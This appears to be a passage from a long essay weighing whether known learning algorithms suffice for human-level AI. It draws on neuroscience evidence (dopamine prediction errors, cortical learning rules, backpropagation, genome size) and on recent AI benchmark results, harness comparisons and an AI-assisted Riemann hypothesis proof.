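Legg's most likely date for roughly human-level AI was 2025. The mean of his estimate was 2028, and he gave a 90 per cent probability to the years from 2018 to 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that such a narrow range required an explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and AI, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted this could be a selection effect. He also argued that every hint from neuroscience narrows the range of designs that might work. This is true only if the hints are right, since a mistaken one would lead engineers to the wrong designs.

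Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, describes coming to a similar view after first dismissing AI. As a student, he thought AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks" and machine learning was a computer scientist's version of statistics. After learning some cognitive science, he found that the brain's own algorithms looked just as dumb up close. He concluded that narrow AI differs from brains in degree, not in kind, and that broad AI could come from a lot of narrow work if people combined the parts in the right ways. He still didn't expect this soon, and gave human-level AI a probability of about 75 per cent within roughly 300 years if no major disaster intervened. He also thought that brains combine their simple parts in "dazzlingly complex and robust ways", so combining the parts could be most of the work.

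Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on general AI, claimed in 2018 that no radically different algorithms are needed. Tomasik quotes an earlier remark by Goertzel that general intelligence would be a trivial problem with unlimited computing power. The theorist Marcus Hutter has already written down an algorithm that is optimal in theory but would take an astronomical amount of computation to run. Goertzel's 2018 claim is therefore interesting only if it means that known algorithms are enough on computers that people can actually build.

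All three arguments depend on how well brains and algorithms match, and some of the resemblance exists because engineers copied the brain. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018), an essay by the neuroscientist Surya Ganguli, lists many examples. Engineers based the many layers and repeated local filters of image-recognition networks on the visual system. Such a resemblance shows that the borrowed principle is useful, but it isn't independent evidence that engineers and evolution found the same solution. Better evidence comes from cases where researchers developed an algorithm first and then found it in the brain.

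### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

The best-supported case of this kind is reward learning. The learner's task is to predict, at each moment t, all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(t) = E\left[\,r(t) + \gamma\, r(t+1) + \gamma^2\, r(t+2) + \dots\right]$$

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, E means the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A learner could wait until all the rewards had arrived and then correct its predictions, but it would have to remember every prediction it had made along the way. Temporal-difference learning avoids this. A correct prediction must equal the present reward plus the discounted prediction at the next moment, so any gap between the two is an error that the learner can use at once:

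$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma\,\hat{V}(t+1) - \hat{V}(t)$$

The hat marks the learner's current estimate. After each error, the learner changes the estimate for time t by δ(t) times a fraction called the learning rate.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and receives one unit of juice a step later. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come, so its prediction before the light stays at zero.

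| Trial | Prediction at the light | Prediction at the juice | Error when the light comes on | Error between light and juice | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but no juice comes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

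As the monkey learns the task, the error shifts from the juice to the earlier light. After that, juice that arrives on schedule causes no error, but if the juice doesn't arrive, the error is negative.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons behave in much the same way. These cells lie deep in the brain and send dopamine to areas involved in motivation and choice. In one experiment, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. Between 55 and 80 per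 cent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the algorithm in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals behave when they learn. They did not design it to fit dopamine recordings, so comparing the two was a real test, and they matched. But the model needs a separate internal signal for every moment after the light, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that neuroscientists knew virtually nothing about how the brain represents a stimulus over such intervals.

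Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food and an experimenter adds a sound, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food is no longer a surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made dopamine neurons fire artificially in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue. In other experiments, silencing the neurons had the same effect as a negative error.

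Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. In untrained mice, they stimulated one type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens, an area that receives dopamine. The activity of these neurons corresponds to the prediction V. When this activity rose suddenly, dopamine rose briefly, and when it stopped, dopamine dipped. While it stayed constant, dopamine remained slightly below normal. The formula predicts this too, because a constant prediction with no reward gives an error of −(1 − γ)V, which is negative if γ is less than 1. From the size of the effect, they estimated γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would count for about half as much as an immediate one. Earlier studies in mice had found 0.56 and about 0.9. In a separate experiment, they trained mice with artificial dopamine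 stimulation instead of a reward. The expected error signals appeared, but they were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water.

Other findings are harder to fit into the theory. Dudhabhate and Costa report that many dopamine neurons do not signal reward prediction errors, and that the error signal is clearest in cells that project to the nucleus accumbens and nearby areas. Even there, dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, though theorists can explain this with a small change to the model. Dopamine neurons also respond when an expected reward is replaced by a different one of similar value, which some researchers explain by proposing that the brain makes several predictions in parallel. Dudhabhate and Costa see no similar explanation for experiments in which dopamine drives learning without any reward. They think the field is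 probably moving to a new theory that will either greatly improve temporal-difference learning or abandon it.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that each experience adds to learning in the same way. The researchers taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water was coming. Mice with about 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn this, while mice with 600 seconds between trials needed 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time, so removing nine out of ten trials made little difference to how soon the mice learned. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group. A modeller could make the learning rate in the temporal-difference formula proportional to the time between rewards,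 but the formula itself doesn't predict this relationship.

Burke and colleagues propose that the brain learns by looking back from a reward to what came before it, instead of predicting forwards from each cue. Other researchers dispute this, and the question is still open. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a learned association more when they come without warning than when another cue precedes them, and took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, responds that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent, which would protect the original association.

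The evidence for Legg's strongest example is therefore weaker than he thought. Prediction errors of some kind almost certainly play a part in the brain's reward learning, but neuroscientists no longer agree that the 1980s formula describes them. This is a modest setback for the claim that known algorithms are enough, because learning backwards from rewards is also an algorithm that researchers have written down and run, and nobody has shown that it would give a machine abilities that temporal-difference learning cannot.

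### One learning rule for the cortex?

No known algorithm matches the cortex as specifically as one matches dopamine. But some evidence suggests that researchers need to find only one algorithm for the cortex, rather than hundreds. In all mammals, the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, consists of many similar columns with six layers each. Ganguli describes the prevailing view that these columns carry out variations of a single computation. If this single-cortical-algorithm hypothesis is true, whoever finds the learning rule behind vision will also have found the one behind hearing, and perhaps those behind language and planning.

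The best-known experiment suggesting that different parts of the cortex share common principles involved ferrets. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported that it had redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The rewired auditory cortex developed a map of small groups of neurons tuned to particular orientations, similar to the map in visual cortex but less orderly. The ferrets could also learn to respond differently to lights in different places, so they seemed to see, at least crudely. As Michael Nielsen points out in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the tests covered only very basic vision, and the result is limited evidence for common principles.

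Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, argued instead that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures and that intelligence comes from this diversity, not from any single principle. The economist Robin Hanson also stresses how many distinct parts the brain has. Nielsen replies that different structures can come from a common cause, as gravity explains the different motions of comets and planets. This could be true of the brain, but the analogy doesn't prove it.

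Minsky's argument is stronger outside the neocortex. The hippocampus, which supports memory for events, and the cerebellum, which helps make skilled movement automatic, are built quite differently from the neocortex. This is evidence against a single algorithm for the whole brain, but not against a combination of several, which is what Legg described. The ferret experiments also give little support to the claim that known algorithms are enough, because they suggest that the cortex has a general learning rule, but not that engineers already know it.

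### Whether brains could use backpropagation

Since nearly all modern AI learns by backpropagation, it is the obvious candidate for that rule. The 2018 blog post *Brains and backprop* explains why it matters whether brains use it. If they do, evolution and engineers have arrived at the same solution, and the remaining work is mostly engineering. If evolution could have produced backpropagation but produced something else, and brains still learn better than machines, then there is a better algorithm that engineers don't have. If living cells could not have evolved it, we learn little from the comparison, because backpropagation might be better than what evolution found.

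One commenter on the post objected that the important question is whether the brain follows gradients, since backpropagation is only one way to calculate them. This seems right, because an algorithm that reached similar gradients another way would also support the sufficiency claim. The premise that brains learn better has weakened since 2018, because machines have overtaken people at many more tasks.

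*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) sets out the main reasons to doubt that the cortex runs ordinary backpropagation:

- The change in each connection depends on the activity of all the neurons further along, whereas changes in a cortical synapse seem to depend only on the two neurons it joins, perhaps together with a chemical signal sent to many cells at once.
- The network has to run forwards, store its activity, and then run backwards in a separate phase.
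- The backward signals must pass through connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones.

*Brains and backprop* summarises Geoffrey Hinton's replies to several such objections. He argues that a child could learn without labelled experiences because a network can get its errors by trying to reconstruct its own input. He also argues that a neuron could signal both a feature and an error, using its level of activity for the feature and the rate of change for the error. The requirement for matching connections troubled him most, and it led him to give up on the idea of backpropagation in the brain for about ten years. He changed his mind after Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network could still learn with errors sent back through fixed random connections. According to the post, such networks can match ordinary backpropagation if they keep the right signs and use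 a suitable form of normalisation. This shows that exact symmetry is unnecessary, but not that brains use any such method.

The best direct evidence comes from *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether each neuron receives its own teaching signal, as in backpropagation, or all neurons receive the same one, as a general burst of dopamine would provide. This is normally very hard to test, because nobody knows how much a given neuron contributes to a task. The researchers solved this by choosing which neurons would control the task. They linked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. Six mice learned to control the pattern.

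The researchers then compared each neuron's cell body with its distant dendrites, the branches that receive feedback from elsewhere in the brain. When the pattern moved towards the target, the dendritic signals became relatively stronger in the helpful group and weaker in the other, and the reverse happened when it moved away. A single shared signal would have affected both groups alike. Activating a type of inhibitory neuron that acts on these dendrites removed the difference and disrupted learning. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals*, which covers the version published in *Nature* in 2026, notes that neuroscientists had doubted whether brains were precise enough to send such signals.

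This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that brains can't do anything like backpropagation, but the signals differ from backpropagation's in that they reflect whether the error is rising or falling, not how large it is. They are also faint. A statistical classifier using only the dendritic signals could tell successful from unsuccessful trials before the outcome just 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Francioni and colleagues do not know where the signals come from, or how much they change synapses rather than just guide activity at the time. The chosen neurons also controlled the pattern directly, so the experiment did not test backpropagation's special strength, which is working out how neurons many layers back contributed to an error.

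Computer models suggest how dendrites might do that. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) describes a multilayer network whose neurons have separate cell bodies and dendrites. Each dendrite calculates an error as the difference between excitation from higher layers and inhibition from its neighbours, and the network learns under strict biological limits. *Local processors* (October 2026) describes a similar scheme, in which the error is the mismatch between signals from above and signals from the senses.

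None of these schemes has yet displaced backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey from August, concludes that no biologically plausible alternative matches its combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), another survey, notes that researchers have yet to establish which method the brain uses. The current evidence fits both a brain that approximates gradients and one that uses a rule nobody has identified. It gives engineers no practical reason to abandon backpropagation, because a rule that suits living cells better can still work worse on a computer.

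A connection in most artificial networks is a single number, while a biological synapse contains a chemical system with hundreds of kinds of molecules. This complexity may help the brain store memories. Ganguli describes theoretical work on memory networks whose connections, like real ones, have a limited range of strengths. These networks need synapses with complex internal dynamics to store a reasonable amount. Hopfield ran into a version of this problem when he capped his network's weights and it kept only recent memories. Engineers have tried using more complex synapses to stop networks from forgetting an old task when they learn a new one, so if an algorithm is missing, it could plausibly be one for continual learning. The complexity makes emulation harder whether or not it is useful, because a faithful copy would have to capture whatever part of this chemistry holds memories.

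### The genome-size argument

Even if nobody knows the brain's learning rule, the genome limits how complicated the brain's inherited design can be. Nielsen starts with the difference between humans and chimpanzees, on the assumption that it contains most of what is special about human thought:

1. The two genomes differ at about 125 million of their roughly 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA.
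2. Each base pair can be one of four letters and so holds two bits, which makes 250 million bits.
3. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits.
4. English text holds about one bit per letter, so this equals about 25 million words, or 30 King James Bibles.

Nielsen compares that with a full description of the brain's connections. With 100 trillion connections and ten numbers for each, the description would take about 70 quadrillion bits, over half a billion times as many. The genome therefore cannot list every connection. It must specify a general architecture and some principles, and growth and experience determine the rest. Nielsen thinks a group of specialists could together understand a design small enough to fit in the genome.

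He acknowledges that these are very rough estimates. Much of the difference may be minor detail, children need a healthy and stimulating environment, and the key to intelligence may lie in what humans share with chimpanzees. The chimpanzee figure also relies on sequencing from 2007. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on that figure, because even the entire human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, less than a ten-millionth of the size of the description of the connections.

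The argument gives machine learning one advantage over emulation. An emulation has to capture the connections of an adult brain, while a learning system needs only a compact design and enough experience to learn the rest. Machine learning already works this way, since the program that trains a large network is tiny compared with the parameters it produces.

It gives much less support to the claim that the necessary algorithms are already known. A short design can still be very hard to find. Evolution had about 500 million years to develop the vertebrate brain, and a text of 25 million words could describe a great many separate mechanisms. Nielsen himself doubts that anyone will ever write human-level AI in a program of up to a thousand lines. He expects it to take many powerful ideas, and he recommends looking for a simple algorithm mainly because he thinks optimistic researchers discover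 more.

### Innate knowledge and learning from few examples

Some of those 25 million words may contain knowledge rather than learning rules. Nielsen cites behaviour found in all human cultures, including music, dance and basic features of grammar such as verbs and pronouns. A reader commenting on *Brains and backprop* recalls the linguists' argument that children hear too little speech to work out grammar from nothing, so they must be born with something that narrows the possibilities. If so, backpropagation alone would not explain how children acquire language. Language models learn to write grammatical sentences without any built-in grammar, but they train on far more words than a child hears, so their success does not show that a child could do the same.

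Ganguli describes an experiment in which researchers used sleight of hand to show babies one toy that seemed to pass through a wall and another that seemed not to fall when dropped. Given the toys, the babies pushed the first against solid surfaces and dropped the second. They evidently had expectations about how objects behave, and they chose their own tests of what had surprised them. The experiment does not show whether they were born with these expectations or learned them in their first months.

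In 2018 Ganguli also worked out how long a person would need to get as much practice as the AI systems of the time, though people learn the same skills from much less. One speech-recognition system had trained on 11,940 hours of transcribed speech, which would take a person 16 years at two hours a day. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person 30 years at about 450 games a day. A set of questions about images had about 10 million answers, which would take 274 years at 100 a day.

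These comparisons are partly out of date. Ganguli thought that learning from unlabelled data and transferring knowledge to new tasks would help close the gap, and language models now do both. They can often learn a new task from a few examples, but only after training on an enormous amount of ordinary text, which moves much of the gap to an earlier stage of training. The number of examples may also be a poor measure for animals, since Burke and colleagues found that mice learned in the same amount of time from a tenth as many trials when the trials were spread out.

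A person's head start could come from a better learning rule, inherited knowledge or years of unlabelled experience. A better learning rule would count against the claim that known algorithms are enough. Inherited knowledge would count against it less, because a machine might acquire the same knowledge with a known algorithm and more data. Nobody has yet worked out how much each source contributes. The size of the genome doesn't settle the question, because it is consistent both with a newborn brain that knows almost nothing and with one that knows a great deal.

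## The record of learning systems

The systems that engineers have built from known algorithms are a more direct test of whether those algorithms are enough than the comparison with brains, which leaves the question open. If they are enough, engineers should keep closing the gaps between machines and people by combining the algorithms and scaling them up; otherwise, at least one gap should remain until somebody invents a new kind of algorithm.

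### The ingredients of a current system

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI attributes the model to years of research on pretraining (mostly learning to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). Like its competitors, OpenAI doesn't publish the full design of its models, but the main techniques behind such systems are well known, and most of them are old.

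| Ingredient | What it does | Early form | Use in language models like today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Computes how each parameter should change | 1970, popular from 1986 | From the start |
| Next-word prediction | Turns ordinary text into training examples | 1948, in neural networks around 2003 | 2018 |
| Attention | Picks out the relevant parts of the input | 2014, transformer in 2017 | 2018 |
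| Reinforcement learning | Makes choices that earn high scores more probable | Early 1980s in its modern form | 2022 for following instructions, 2024 for long reasoning |
| Search at run time | Tries several approaches before answering | 1950s, in game-playing programs | 2024 |
| Tools | Let the model run code or look things up | 1950s, as programs that call other programs | 2021–2023 |
| External memory | Stores text outside the network and reads it back | 2014, for neural networks | 2020–2023 |

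Attention is the newest entry that changed how a network combines information. Its lookup step is also the update rule of a modern Hopfield network. Since 2017 engineers have mostly put older ideas to new uses. In 2024, for instance, they began using reinforcement learning to train language models to write out long chains of reasoning, in which a model can try an approach, find an error and start again. Chess programs of the 1950s also tried moves before choosing one, though they followed explicit rules.

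Attention was not yet known in 2012, but every ingredient in the table was known by the end of 2017, at least in an early form. This is good evidence for the versions of the sufficiency claim that allow combination and engineering, unless the companies are using a new learning algorithm that they have kept secret.

### How much came from ideas and how much from scale

Researchers measure a new algorithm's contribution by how much computing power it saves. A method that matches an older one's result with a tenth of the computing power has a tenfold "compute-equivalent gain".

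*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied this measure to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed to predict text to a given standard halved every eight to nine months. Over eleven years, that is a reduction by a factor of between 26,000 and 93,000. Even so, the study attributes only 5 to 40 per cent of the improvement in performance to algorithms and the rest to greater computing power.

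The division relies on Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. With two factors and a gain g, the share that goes to scale is

$$\phi_{\text{scale}} = \tfrac12\, g(\text{scale}) + \tfrac12\,\bigl[\,g(\text{both}) - g(\text{algorithms})\,\bigr]$$

Suppose scale alone would improve a score by 2 points, better algorithms alone by 1, and both together by 6. The remaining 3 points, half of the total gain, appear only when both are present. The method splits them evenly, so scale gets 3.5 points and algorithms get 2.5. The percentages are a convention for dividing the credit, so they can't show what would have happened without one of the factors.

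The balance also varies between fields. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied the same method to image classification. It attributed 30 to 55 per cent of the improvement to computing power and found algorithms about as important. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, but computing power later overtook them.

Newer work suggests that the proportion of computing power an algorithm saves can vary with scale, rather than staying constant as had been assumed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one step at a time, with the transformer. The second was the 2022 "Chinchilla" finding that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Developers at the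 frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those with small models gained far less, roughly in line with improvements in hardware.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) expresses the distinction with a simple model, in which capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

An algorithm that raises b helps equally at every scale, while one that raises k helps large models more. If a new method raised k by 10 per cent and left b unchanged, the old method would need F^1.1 FLOP to match what the new one does with F. That is 100 times as much computing power when F is 10²⁰ and about 316 times as much when F is 10²⁵.

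Steeper slopes make it hard to tell whether progress came from ideas or from scale, because the transformer would have been a modest improvement without large computers, which would have achieved much less without it. They also make it hard to tell whether an essential algorithm is missing. An idea that looks unimpressive in a small experiment may be the one that matters, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that researchers may need a lot of computing power to recognise it. The missing algorithm, if there is one, could already be in a paper that few people read. It would then count as known, and the claim that known algorithms are enough would be true even though nobody could have said which ones were needed.

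*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that AI systems that do AI research might find much better algorithms and still make only limited progress until someone builds the computers to exploit them.

### One model, two scores

These estimates don't separate new ideas from new combinations of old ones, and those for language models stop in 2023. Engineers can also change a finished model's harness, the software around it that determines what input the model receives at each step, what information it can retain and which tools it can use. Changing the harness comes closer to isolating the effect of combining old ideas, because the model's parameters stay the same.

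The clearest results come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It gives a system small turn-based games without instructions, so the system must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions the system took with a human baseline, so people also lose points for wasted actions. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

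ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
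|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published the two widely quoted scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, together and for the same model, so the difference between them can't be progress over time. The scores also come from different effort settings, and at maximum effort in both harnesses the gap is 35.9 points.

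Many people instead compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so this comparison credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the technology site Paktechstan, gives later Standard scores of 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had a gap like Astra's, scoring 49.8 per cent in the Standard harness and 97.5 per cent with an adapter.

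OpenAI had already run a similar experiment on Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

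Nobody retrained either model between runs or gave it a new learning rule. The difference came from memory. For Astra, memory mattered more than reasoning time, since the adapter beat the best Standard score by 34 points even with reasoning effort set to none. This fits the view that some apparent gaps in ability come from how engineers combine the parts.

But the adapter alone didn't create this ability. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning and continue from summaries, so the Standard harness removes something the model has learned to rely on. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the harm from that removal rather than the benefit of a new combination. Compaction might also count as a new algorithm under a strict definition, since it changes how the system combines information while running. That definition seems too strict to be useful, because the model only writes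 a summary and then reads it.

### Long tasks and hard mathematics

Sarma and colleagues proposed long multistep tasks as one test of whether scaling is enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of them. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log h - \log t)}}$$

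Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours without a mistake.

METR's time-horizon estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR tracks these figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to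 its February progress report (METR 2026). When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, there is too little data to show where its success rate drops to half. METR had already added longer tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models (METR 2026), but those tasks soon became too easy as well. The record up to 16 hours favours the claim that known algorithms are enough, but the measure can't distinguish continued progress from a stall beyond that point.

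Mathematics shows a similar pattern. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 problems, on which OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent. The two sets differ slightly, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the correction can't explain most of the rise.

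Benchmarks with known answers are weak evidence of whether a system can find something new. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the logic. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists his own checks at MIT, in which all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

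According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that no human fully understands the proof yet.

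It is now very hard to argue that learned systems can only rearrange solutions from their training data. The proof is weaker evidence that a machine can do all of a mathematician's work, because Alpöge chose the problem and steered Claude towards a promising approach. Lean also checks every step exactly, which is ideal for search and reinforcement learning, and most intellectual work has no comparable check. Because Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, outsiders can't verify whether it contained any new algorithm.

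### What current systems still lack

Continual learning is the clearest gap. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before release, partly because training on something new can damage what the model already knows. For example, suppose a program multiplies two inputs by the parameters w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. It first learns to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and gradient descent from zero gives w₁ = w₂ = 1. Then it learns to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only w₁ affects this answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 while w₂ stays at 1. The program now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. Training on both tasks together would have found w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which solve both.

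Engineers therefore mix old examples with new ones in training, or leave the parameters unchanged and give the model notes, summaries and searchable records. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that this second method can work very well over the course of a game. Faisal reports that the winning entry in the ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition extended it by giving a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and letting it search that history with code. Written memory may not be enough for a job that takes months to learn, because some skills are hard to put into notes, and a model that has to look up everything it has learned may never become fluent.

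The evidence on sample efficiency, the amount of experience a system needs to learn, has become much more mixed. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that the number of actions would still distinguish people from machines, even in games that a machine could solve. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. That is efficient learning within a game, but the comparison leaves out the model's earlier training and everything the human testers had learned in their lives.

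ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles in which a system must infer each rule from a few examples, provides limited evidence about learning with less preparation. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25 per cent. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), her system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

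Hopfield's doubt about unfamiliar situations has less support than it did in 2020, because Astra handled games it had never seen. It wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan. In a different harness that let it run code, it built tools for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving guards. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize itself says they don't capture the open-endedness of the real world.

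Ordinary office work is less tidy, and reliability matters more there. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, this would mean about 91 per cent accuracy on a single attempt. An employer would still have to check the work, because the model got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

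### LeCun, Marcus and the replies

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his response to Musk, who had taken the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere in all conditions despite billions of hours of training data. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does "with no prior training".

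One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and the same goes for the eight-year-old. Another pointed to the driverless cars that already carry passengers. The first reply is fair, but the difficulty remains because a child's experience includes nothing like billions of hours of driving. LeCun explains the difference by saying that people learn a model of how the physical world behaves. He wants machines to learn one from video and other sensory data instead of mainly from text.

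If human-level AI means the whole range of intellectual work, a system could qualify without driving a car or clearing a table. LeCun's examples matter only if the same weakness limits intellectual work, for example in engineering or in planning around unexpected events. Even then, his alternative is another learned system. He gives reasons to doubt that scaling language models is enough, but no reason to expect brain emulation to come first.

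Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise badly beyond their training examples. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he warned that the scaling laws might not last and that larger models would not bring genuine comprehension. He recommended combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the older approach to AI that uses explicit rules and variables.

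The essay was wrong as a forecast of a general halt. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and models have since gone from unreliable arithmetic to research mathematics. Marcus's warning about reliability has held up better, as the spreadsheet results show. His call for hybrids also looks better than it did in 2022. Claude's proof depended on Lean, which manipulates symbols by exact rules, and Astra represented its games as logical rules. Marcus had recommended building such rules into the network, but engineers did not have to do so. The trained model learned to write the symbols and use ordinary software to check them.

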